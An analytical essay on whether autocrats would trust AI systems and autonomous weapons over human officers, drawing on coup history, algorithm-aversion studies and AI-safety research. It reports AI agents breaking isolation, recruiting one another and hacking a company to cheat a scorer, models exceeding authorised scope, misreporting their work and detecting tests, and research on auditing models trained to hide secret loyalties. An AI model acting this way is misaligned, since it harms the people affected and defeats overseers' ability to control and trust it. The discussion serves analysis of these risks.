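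Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tried a wider range of methods on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. The behaviours included secret geopolitical loyalties and milder faults such as flattery. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right about 36 percent of the time with ordinary conversation, and 58 percent with the best additional tool. That tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of attempts on the models that were easiest to audit. On the hardest ones, which had learned the behaviour from examples and had the most effective training against confessing, it was hardly any better than conversation. These figures are averages over all 14 behaviours, so they do not show how often an investigator would find a disloyal model.

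An autocrat can usually list his enemies, which helps when checking an AI for hidden loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that because a secret loyalty serves a specific person or group, defenders have something definite to search for. They could test the AI for loyalty to each suspect in turn, but they would also have to guess what activates the loyalty. With 20 suspects, 50 possible circumstances and 20 test conversations for each pair, they would need 20,000 conversations, and they would have to start again after every major update. Testing takes longer the more people the ruler suspects, and it may still miss a loyalty to someone he trusts and so left off the list.

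The ruler also has to choose who runs the tests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* (2026) observes that American officials have every incentive to look for models that favour a company or a foreign state, but none to look for models that favour the officials themselves. An autocrat's security chief has the same incentives, and would probably not tell the ruler if tests showed that the palace's AI system secretly favoured the chief.

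None of this research found a secretly loyal AI inside a government. The nearest thing to a real case in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is a widely available model that consistently looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior is much less serious than a coup, and it may have been unintended.

### Ten commanders or one model

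Copying makes machines attractive to a ruler, but it also means that one fault can affect all of them. Suppose that ten commanders guard the capital, that a coup needs six of them, and that each is disloyal with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others. The chance that at least six are disloyal is

Σ (from k = 6 to 10) C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10 − k) ≈ 0.00015,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k commanders out of ten. That is about 0.015 percent. Now suppose that a single AI model fills all ten posts, and that it has a 1 percent chance of a fault that would turn it against the ruler. Every copy has the same fault, so the chance of a coup is 1 percent. Each machine is ten times as trustworthy as the man it replaced, yet a coup has become nearly seventy times as likely.

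This comparison unfairly favors human subordinates over the machine, because real plotters recruit their colleagues instead of waiting to find that five of them happen to be disloyal too. Davidson told Filan about a tactic from Singh's book, in which plotters call the senior officers to a meeting and announce that everyone there has agreed to a coup, and nobody objects. Some officers may have agreed to nothing, but each now thinks the others have.

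Suppose instead that disloyal commanders can recruit others. The chance that at least one of the ten is disloyal is 65 percent. If at least one is, let r be the chance that a plot grows to six commanders before anyone reports it. The chance of a coup is then 0.65 × r. The commanders are more dangerous than the model if r is more than about 1.5 percent, and more than three times as dangerous if r is 5 percent.

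So the answer depends on how low the ruler's coup-proofing keeps r. A ruler whose coup-proofing works has the most to lose by putting one model in every post, but one whose officers talk freely may gain from it.

A ruler could also buy his machines from different makers, for the same reason he might keep rival armies. Forethought recommends that governments do this for critical systems. If each of ten separately built models had an independent 1 percent chance of turning on him, the chance that six would do so would be about one in five billion. That figure is not credible, because models learn from much of the same text and makers borrow one another's methods, so the risks are not independent. The calculation also assumes that machines, unlike officers, do not recruit one another.

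### What happened to obedience in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had made impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 eventually took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

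The way the agents joined looks a lot like recruitment. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack quickly took part. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the common effort and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, under pressure from other agents who acted as recruiters. At least one agent refused to join after reasoning that the attack was malicious, and a reader quotes that reasoning under the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

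The incident is evidence against the idea that a machine has no allies. Nobody had organized these agents into a faction, but like the Mamluks they could act together. The incident also weakens the case for mixing models, since agents running on at least two different models took part, though OpenAI had made both. It does not show that AI systems want to overthrow anybody. The agents cheated to get a passing score, so they were still, in a sense, pursuing the task that OpenAI had set them. Machines also need a way to communicate before they can cooperate like this. A system that checks tax returns on an isolated computer cannot reach its peers, while a network of military systems that share information might.

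The investigation was also limited. The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their account, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) lists what METR would like such inquiries to establish, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, which was still unknown. A ruler whose machines did something similar would need to know this before he could trust the next version.

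In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it had behaved in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users accurately what it had done. The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits. A ruler wants a commander who presses on when the enemy resists but stops when the palace tells him to, and in this case a skilled developer lost some of the model's restraint while training it to persist.

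The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised cyberattack in 29.2 percent of simulation runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of bounds but went ahead anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The testers ran the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it may have behaved as it did because it suspected a simulation, so the figures do not show how often it would misbehave for an ordinary customer. They may be a better guide for a ruler who has a system's safeguards removed so that it will carry out orders its maker forbids.

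In another incident, on 20 September, a different OpenAI model running as an agent in training got around a restriction that should have kept it offline and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The delay did little harm in this case, but a coup can be over in less time.

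In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. By then the company had resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the new model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it does what people intend. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, a habit rulers already know from their officials. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This weakens one of the main reasons for preferring a machine to a general, which is that a ruler can test the machine's loyalty a thousand times with staged conspiracies. The ruler learns little from those tests if the system can tell a staged conspiracy from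 a real one.

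## Whether distrustful people prefer machines

A ruler choosing between a general and a machine will go by how much he trusts each, whatever the tests show. The argument's second premise is that he expects the machine to be less likely to betray him. Hundreds of psychology experiments on students, online volunteers and a few officials give some idea of whether people who distrust other people turn to machines instead, though none of them studied dictators.

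### Three reactions to a machine's advice

Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from a machine and not a person, and algorithm aversion means giving it less weight for that reason. Either can be sensible. For example, someone who believes a weather model over his neighbour shows algorithm appreciation, and is usually right to do so.

Automation bias is the mistake of following a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, mention two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot air-defence missiles, in which three people died. The missile system's automated tracking and identification failed, and the organisation habitually left the system on its automatic settings.

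Algorithm appreciation affects whether a ruler installs a machine in the first place, and automation bias affects what he does once it has wrongly implicated a minister.

### The founding experiments

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people at a university laboratory to play an admissions officer and predict how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw how far off each one was, some made 15 predictions of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own next ten predictions or the model's, at a dollar for each one that came close.

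Participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even though it predicted more accurately than they did. Four more studies, with between 206 and 1,036 participants each, supported this result. In one task, predicting how American states rank by airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the human and the model make forecasts, and 83 percent of them saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The correlation between seeing both forecasters and choosing the human was about 0.38 in the first study and between 0.12 and 0.23 in the three others that allow the comparison.

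Dietvorst and colleagues think people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In their first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no predictions, and 2.5 among those who had seen the model's predictions. The human predictions were worse, but seeing them significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of four studies.

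Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite tendency. They measured how far people moved towards advice. If E₁ is a person's first estimate, A the advice and E₂ the final estimate, then

weight on advice = (E₂ − E₁) / (A − E₁).

Scores run from 0 for someone who ignores the advice to 1 for someone who adopts it completely. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm scored an average of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. So a person who first guessed 143 pounds would typically have moved to 152 on an algorithm's advice and 149 on other people's. The standardised difference, d, was 0.42, so the average person in the algorithm group relied on the advice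 more than about two thirds of the other group did.

The same thing happened when people forecast which songs would be popular and whether strangers would find each other attractive. Academic researchers who tried to predict the attraction result expected aversion to algorithms.

The preference for algorithms weakened in two situations that matter for a ruler. When participants chose whose estimate would determine their pay, 88 percent preferred the algorithm's to another participant's, but only 66 percent preferred it to their own. Logg and colleagues also compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals who worked on American national security. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

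These results conflict less than they seem to. The people who appreciated algorithms had not seen them make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants were also fairly willing to choose the model before they had seen it perform. People often trust an unfamiliar machine at first and stop trusting it once they see it err.

However, a ruler may seldom learn that his machine was wrong. Suppose a surveillance system names a colonel as a plotter and the ruler arrests him. No coup follows, but that would be true whether or not the colonel was plotting, so the ruler can't tell if the system was right. If the system misses a plot, he may find out only after he has lost power. So he could remain in the early, trusting stage for years with machines used to find traitors, though he would learn of more visible failures, such as a drone crash, much sooner.

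Autocrats also have less reason than most people to fear being stuck with a machine's mistakes, because they can overrule almost any adviser. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

### What later studies found

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools 442 such results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, and that preference was stronger (d = 0.50). Jackson Lu, a co-author, stresses in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people must meet both conditions to prefer AI.

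If rulers are similar, they will readily let a machine search a million phone records but will be slower to let it decide whether a friend of thirty years has turned against them, because that judgment seems to require knowing the friend.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and found a mild aversion on average (d = 0.21), which had almost disappeared in the most recent years. Aversion was stronger in public safety than in business. The paper found the most negative responses to machines with bodies, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation?* found stronger appreciation for robots than for software. These conflicting findings give little basis for predicting how anyone would feel about a robot bodyguard.

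The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis of studies of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. People rated advice from AI and from humans about equally, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. The preference was weaker when the matter felt remote. A possible coup feels immediate to a ruler, so this finding counts against the second premise.

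### Does distrust of people become trust in machines?

These averages combine trusting and suspicious people, so they may not describe a ruler who fears his staff. A few studies look at distrust itself.

Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, studied attitudes to software that decides which online posts to remove. According to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, people who distrusted other humans trusted the software more. This fits the argument, but it is only a correlation. Distrustful people may differ from trusting ones in other ways, such as their politics or how much time they spend online.

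*Who Listens to AI?* (Shu, Jia and He, 2026) examined a fear that is closer to a ruler's. People with high attachment anxiety worry that those close to them will abandon them. The paper concluded that such people may appreciate algorithms irrationally and therefore adopt wrong advice. However, an anxious person who wants reassurance is rather different from a ruler who suspects that his guards have been bribed.

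The best evidence that doubts about people can make machines look better by comparison comes from an experiment with more than 11,000 respondents in several European countries. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that respondents who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters became less worried about discrimination by AI. Those who first thought about AI became more worried about human recruiters. However, the experiment measured people's worries, not whether they chose a human or an AI. That difference could matter for both employers and autocrats, because people tend to favor AI more in their opinions than in their decisions.

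Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, let participants choose whether a person or an algorithm would decide how to redistribute money, to find out whether people would pick the algorithm for its impartiality. Most preferred the algorithm, but concern about human bias did not explain the preference. A ruler could likewise prefer machines for reasons unrelated to distrust.

Whether people prefer a machine may depend on which human would otherwise decide. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel hypothesise that Americans would rather have their own party's politicians make decisions than an AI, but become more willing to hand decisions to AI when the other party is in power. If rulers think this way, they will keep a trusted cousin but use AI to replace a general they inherited from a predecessor.

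Distrust can also spread from people to their machines. In Britain and Japan, people who trust the government are more willing to accept AI in government offices. A citizen who thinks a ministry is corrupt has little reason to trust software that the ministry bought and set up. A ruler who distrusts his defence ministry could reason the same way about its drones, and so trust both his generals and the drones less.

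None of these studies isolates betrayal, which is what a ruler fears most. Economists have come closer with simple games. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004), Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser asked people how good the odds had to be before they would risk some money. People demanded better odds when another person could choose to take the money than when chance alone decided. Bohnet and colleagues later found the same pattern in six countries, including China and Oman. So people seem to dislike betrayal itself, beyond the loss it causes. That would favour a machine if the ruler sees its failures as bad luck, but not if he blames them on a treacherous engineer.

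A ruler might also use machines without trusting them much, because a machine needs only to seem less dangerous than the person it would replace. PsyPost's *The trust paradox of AI* describes a 2022 survey in which 1,008 Americans supported uses of AI that they distrusted. The gap between support and trust was widest for police surveillance, followed by armed drones. People were more supportive when humans and machines shared control.

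### Why machines seem impartial

People who think officials are corrupt may prefer a machine because it has no relatives to hire and gains nothing from a bribe. Albania's government made roughly this argument for the AI "minister" it put in charge of public tenders in 2025.

A system that people perceive as impartial may not be, depending on what it learned from and who controls it. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down women's applications, because it had learned from past applications, mostly from men. The tool had no stake in hiring men, but it reproduced a preference in its data. An official can also bias a system on purpose, by choosing which cases it receives or changing the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A corrupt official might prefer to use such a system, because a decision that appears to come from a computer attracts less suspicion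 than one that comes from him.

A ruler could make the same mistake about a security system that learns to recognise disloyalty from ten years of files compiled by the secret police. If the police spent those years pursuing officers from one province, the system will probably flag officers from that province too. The ruler may take this as independent confirmation that the police were right, even though the system learned the pattern from their files.

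The ruler also wants a system that favours nobody except him, whereas a truly impartial anti-corruption system would report his son along with everyone else's. The experiments on impartiality are relevant to his hope that a machine will not favour a rival, but they do not test whether people expect machines to be biased in their favour.

### Following AI in a military task

Horowitz and Kahn studied how far people rely on AI in a task closer to war. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in China and Russia, where they represented only adults in cities.

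Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten harder ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or completely obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore. It came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

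People with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little are overconfident, and those who know more recognise its limits. Their measure of background combines knowledge, familiarity and experience, so reading about AI in the news or using an application that relies on it could raise a person's score.

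A ruler who has seen a few impressive demonstrations is probably near the top of this curve. But the top is only five percentage points above the rate for people who know least, and the factors the researchers measured explain very little of why only some people changed their answers. The main measure also counts every change of answer, including those from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on AI, not just how often it misled them.

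The comparison between human and machine is more relevant to a ruler's choice. People followed the human more often than the AI when the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was still in testing. They apparently gave an unproven machine more credit than an unproven analyst. A ruler who has spent years promoting loyal but mediocre officers may well see his staff as unproven. If so, coup-proofing could make machines attractive to him even when they are not very good.

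Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a reasonable stand-in for the people who would identify aircraft, because fairly junior personnel do that job. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it is no reason to think a president would behave the same way.

### From volunteers to rulers

None of the participants in these experiments was an autocrat, and they usually risked no more than a small bonus. Dietvorst's laboratory participants could earn ten dollars for accurate forecasts, and Logg's national security professionals were competing for an iPad. Horowitz and Kahn note that earlier research found people more cautious about algorithms when decisions matter more. But a ruler's stakes are higher partly because the people he would otherwise rely on might kill him, and the experiments did not reproduce that danger.

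Power may also affect whether rulers take a machine's advice. In *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011), Kelly See and colleagues found that powerful people took less advice because they were more confident in their own judgement, and that their judgements were less accurate as a result. Logg's professionals also discounted advice from every source. If rulers do the same, they may discount a machine's advice as much as a minister's.

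The main job of a bodyguard or a censor, though, is to follow orders. A ruler who thinks he knows best has little use for another adviser, but he may welcome a machine that obeys without arguing. The experiments provide little evidence about this kind of delegation, because nearly all of them tested whether people accept a machine's judgement, not whether they would rather give an order to a machine than to a person.

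The evidence on officials also gives some reason to doubt automation bias. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no sign that they followed an algorithm more blindly than a human expert. The study took place shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that had helped the Dutch authorities wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud, so the civil servants may have been unusually careful.

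In an earlier experiment with members of the public, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. For a suspicious ruler, this tendency may be more dangerous than a general faith in machines. He could dismiss a system's warnings about his brother as a technical fault, then accept its warning about a general he already dislikes. A sycophantic system, which tends to tell users what they want to hear, may name that general because the ruler's questions have shown whom he suspects.

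## Soldiers who can refuse orders and weapons that cannot

A ruler can ignore his generals' advice, but he needs his soldiers to obey him, which gives them three ways to limit his power. They can stage a coup, as Tiani did in Niger. They can refuse a particular order, often an order to fire on a crowd. Or they can stay in their barracks while somebody else overthrows him. Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack, might remove all three of these limits.

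### Refusing, changing sides and standing aside

On 18 May 1989, with protesters filling Tiananmen Square, Major General Xu Qinxian left hospital to collect his orders from the Beijing Military Region. His 38th Group Army was to send 15,000 troops into the capital within two days, with weapons, ammunition and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Human Rights in China's transcript of his court martial, records that he asked which weapons his superiors meant and objected after learning that they included heavy machine guns. He said the protests were a political movement that needed a political solution, and that if the leaders had to use force, the police should be enough. He also said that good and bad people would be mixed together in Beijing, without the clear battle lines of a war. He added that his superiors had appointed him and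 could also dismiss him.

Xu's refusal was narrow. He telephoned the order to his unit's political commissar, left others to work out who would command, and did nothing to stop the troops from moving. He told the court that the unit should carry out the order but that he had not wanted to take part. His lawyer called this passive non-execution, which he distinguished from obstructing troops or inciting a rebellion. Xu went to prison for five years, a sentence that *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* calls relatively lenient. The army went in without him, and on 3 and 4 June soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, or thousands by some estimates, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*.

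General Xu's refusal did not save the protesters, but it worried the authorities. The prosecutor complained that leaflets in the square had called Xu a hero of democracy, and that his refusal had encouraged the protesters and made the other troops' task harder.

In the Philippines in 1986, refusals spread through the armed forces. President Ferdinand Marcos uncovered a coup plot among officers close to his defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile. On 22 February Enrile barricaded himself in a military camp in Manila, and General Fidel Ramos joined the revolt with a few hundred soldiers. Marcos had more than enough troops to crush them, but huge crowds filled the avenue outside, and marines in armoured vehicles stopped rather than drive through the people. On 24 February a marine colonel ordered to shell the rebels kept stalling, and the crews of a helicopter unit landed in the rebel camp and changed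 sides. Marcos fled the country the next day.

On 11 February 1979, with the Shah already abroad and revolutionaries fighting in Tehran, Iran's generals declared the army neutral and ordered the troops back to barracks. Without the army's support, the government the Shah had left behind fell the same day.

These cases are famous partly because the soldiers did not do what the ruler wanted. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) examined 40 episodes of nonviolent mass protest against authoritarian regimes. The military repressed the protesters in nearly half of them. The next most common outcome was that it shifted loyalty to the opposition, and in six episodes it staged a coup. A ruler who calls in the army therefore has good reason to wonder whether it will obey, but also a fair chance that it will.

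An autocrat may also owe his position to soldiers who refuse orders. In a typical military coup, Davidson told Filan, a senior general orders battalions to seize important buildings. The plan fails if the battalions stay where they are. In August 1991 hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. KGB commandos balked at storming the Russian parliament, where the coup's opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. A ruler whose weapons obey every order gives up this protection and has to make sure no plotter ever reaches the controls.

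### The argument that machines remove the limit

Most of the debate about autonomous weapons has been about wars between states. In a 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, the researcher Heather Roff argued that authoritarian regimes would have strong incentives to acquire them for use at home.

Roff started from a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, in which a leader survives by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps him in power. A ruler who relies on violence has to keep the people who carry it out content, because they could stop. If he had autonomous weapons linked to systems that track people's movements, faces and online activity, he would no longer have to pay a large police force or militia, and he could frighten the members of his coalition instead of rewarding them. He also would not have to worry that the weapons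 would turn against his policies. Roff expected that regimes unable to build such weapons would buy them, on the black market if necessary.

Roff considered two objections. The first was that leaders need large bureaucracies, whose members want something in return for their support. She agreed that this had been true of nearly every regime so far, but all of those regimes had relied on people to terrorise other people, so their history might be a poor guide. The second was that constant surveillance and terror rarely work for long, because people eventually rise up. She thought this might well happen in some countries, but that a ruler with natural resources or foreign aid could survive, and that others would then imitate him.

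Roff's argument is about incentives, and she did not name a ruler who had acted on them. The ruler she describes wants autonomous weapons because they are cheap and because they are reliable, and only the second motive relates to distrust.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that institutions serve people's interests partly because they cannot function without people. Security forces limit a government in two ways. A government that antagonises its soldiers too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, risks a coup or an uprising that the soldiers do nothing to stop. Soldiers can also refuse certain orders, either collectively or individually, as Xu did. The paper predicts that automation will weaken both limits, while better surveillance will help the state stop protests before they grow.

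Kulveit and colleagues list control as one reason for states to adopt AI. Unlike human officials, AI systems would not build independent power bases, take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction, at least "if successfully controlled". That is a large condition, given how OpenAI's agents behaved in July 2026. They also expect foreign competition and administrative efficiency to push states to adopt AI. The limit that soldiers place on a government could therefore disappear even in a country whose leader trusted his army completely.

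Rulers had ways to make soldiers less likely to refuse orders long before they had robots. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy rules a mostly Shia population, and it has recruited many of its police and soldiers from Sunni communities abroad, including in Pakistan. These recruits have few relatives among the protesters they might face, which removes some of their reasons to refuse. A ruler who relies on them therefore has less to gain from machines than one with an army of local conscripts.

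Designers also partly determine whether a weapon can refuse orders. In April 2025 Forethought wrote that existing military AI was built only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law. Its researchers want future autonomous weapons to refuse illegal orders. More tentatively, they suggest that such weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to put down any human insurrection. An autocrat who feared both his people and his officers would want weapons that obeyed even those orders, and would probably choose suppliers willing to build them.

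### How small a machine force might suffice

Forethought's researchers think a coup would not require a fully automated army, because small forces have often carried out coups. They say that 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 deposed Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast's description of an interview with Davidson, perhaps only 10,000 obedient military drones could seize power.

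That figure is an estimate by analogy with past coups, and Forethought is considering AI far more capable than today's. The small groups in those coups also won because everybody else stayed out of the way, which weakens the analogy. Forethought lists the usual reasons, such as fear of bloodshed, apparent popular support, inertia, and confusion that lasts until it is too late to act. When someone does intervene, a small force can lose quickly. In Gabon, French troops put M'Ba back in office within days. The success of the ten soldiers in Ghana therefore shows how passive the rest of the army was, not how much force it takes to beat an army.

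The number of machines a ruler needs to keep power depends on the threat. Against a coup, he may need only enough to hold the palace until the plotters give up, much as Quinlivan's second armies only had to stop the units nearest the capital. Against a popular uprising, he may need to control the streets of several cities for weeks. Drones that can kill a tank crew are little use for clearing a square unless the ruler is willing to massacre the people in it.

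### Nuclear weapons and a few trusted agents

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) suggest in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could keep control of them. They think this could especially appeal to a regime that fears a coup or other interference by its military elite.

However, they put more weight on a nuclear state's fear that it lacks a secure second strike, meaning the ability to retaliate after an enemy has attacked first. A state that is confident of this ability has little reason to accept the risks of automation. One that thinks a first strike could destroy its missiles, or cut its leaders off from them, may accept those risks to respond faster or to make retaliation certain.

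Their best-known example is Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that the Soviet Union reportedly built to retaliate even if a surprise attack had killed its leaders. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would activate it during a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for the light, radiation, seismic shocks and pressure of nuclear explosions. If they detected an explosion, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, it passed launch authority directly to duty officers in an underground bunker, whose task was to fire special rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos below. People still made the last decision, but the system bypassed the commanders normally above them in the chain of command.

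There are conflicting accounts of Perimeter. In interviews that Horowitz and colleagues cite, Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov said that the Soviet Union had investigated and possibly developed such a system, but had never put it into service. They may have meant a fully automatic version. Varfolomei Korobushin and Vitalii Kataev described a system in operation, but left it unclear how much of it was automatic.

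The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, so it could not deter an American attack. Former officers explained that it was meant to influence the Soviet leaders themselves. If they received an ambiguous warning of an American attack, they would feel pressure to launch their missiles before losing them, but they could wait because Perimeter assured retaliation.

Fear of an American first strike explains Perimeter's design much better than fear of Soviet officers does. The system would act only after a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and lost contact with the General Staff, when a coup would hardly matter. It would then give a few officers in a bunker the power to launch, which a leader who mainly feared his officers would be unlikely to want.

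Distrust could still have played a smaller part. The simplest way to guarantee retaliation after the leaders' deaths is to authorise generals in advance to launch on their own, but the generals would then hold that authority in peacetime too. Perimeter withheld it until the leaders were probably dead. A leader who feared both Washington and his own high command might like this arrangement, but that is an inference from the design. The former officers explained the system as a response to American missiles.

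The United States, whose presidents had little reason to fear a coup, also automated parts of its nuclear command. From 1968, Strategic Air Command had a system that, once a person had started it, could keep transmitting emergency orders after an attack had destroyed the command centres. Nuclear automation is therefore weak evidence that leaders distrust their officers, unless it also takes control away from those officers in peacetime.

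A ruler who removes officers from the nuclear chain of command also loses their judgement. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported, with the highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning and put the chance of a real attack at about even. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Petrov was valuable that night because he was willing to doubt a machine, a quality close to the one that led Xu's superiors to consider him unreliable.

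A computer also failed to free Soviet leaders from subordinates who told them what they wanted to hear. The KGB developed a program called VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to warn when the Soviet Union would have to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike. The program's results then strengthened that belief. Horowitz and colleagues add that many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more willing to trust the program's numbers.

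### The people behind the machines

The argument's third premise is that machines can do enough of the work, but they cannot yet replace all of an army's soldiers. In May, Smith (2026) wrote in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* that AI could guide drones to their targets and often choose the targets, but was not yet coordinating large numbers of drones. He expected it to do so very soon. UnHerd reports that drone operators wearing video goggles do most of the fighting in Ukraine.

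Those operators need other people. A Ukrainian crew flying small attack drones typically includes a pilot, a second operator who navigates or watches through another drone, and somebody to prepare the explosives. Technicians repair the drones, and drivers deliver them. Bigger aircraft can need far more people. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. In Ukraine, ground robots have carried supplies, evacuated the wounded and attacked Russian positions, mostly under remote control. Soldiers still have to load them, charge them and retrieve them when they get stuck.

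A palace guard of drones would also need people to keep it running. A small battery-powered drone can stay up for perhaps half an hour, so a constant patrol requires a ground crew or automatic charging stations that someone has to maintain. Anyone who handles the batteries, explosives or radio links can disable the guard without giving it an order.

The ruler can still gain a lot even if his weapons are not fully autonomous. A commenter on Roff's post in *Duck of Minerva* imagined riot-control robots that needed a good deal of human supervision. The ruler could need fewer operators than he had needed police. Digital records would make the operators easier to monitor, and they could work unarmed in a handful of buildings, where a few armed loyalists could control many of them.

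A ruler can avoid relying on soldiers he doubts if the machines need fewer people than he trusts. Suppose, for illustration, that he trusts 500 relatives and clansmen, and guarding the capital takes 5,000 soldiers. He has to fill the other 4,500 places with men he doubts. If machines let 400 people do the same job, he can fill every place from his own circle, even if none of the machines is fully autonomous. This would appeal to rulers who already fill key posts with relatives, as the rulers Quinlivan studied did.

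The same reduction makes each remaining person more dangerous. If a plot needs a tenth of the force, the plotters must recruit 500 of the 5,000 soldiers but only 40 of the 400 operators. The helicopter crews in Manila were a tiny part of Marcos's forces, yet their defection gave the rebels air power and showed other officers which side was winning. The ruler also has to let in technicians from outside the family if his cousins cannot repair a jammed radio link.

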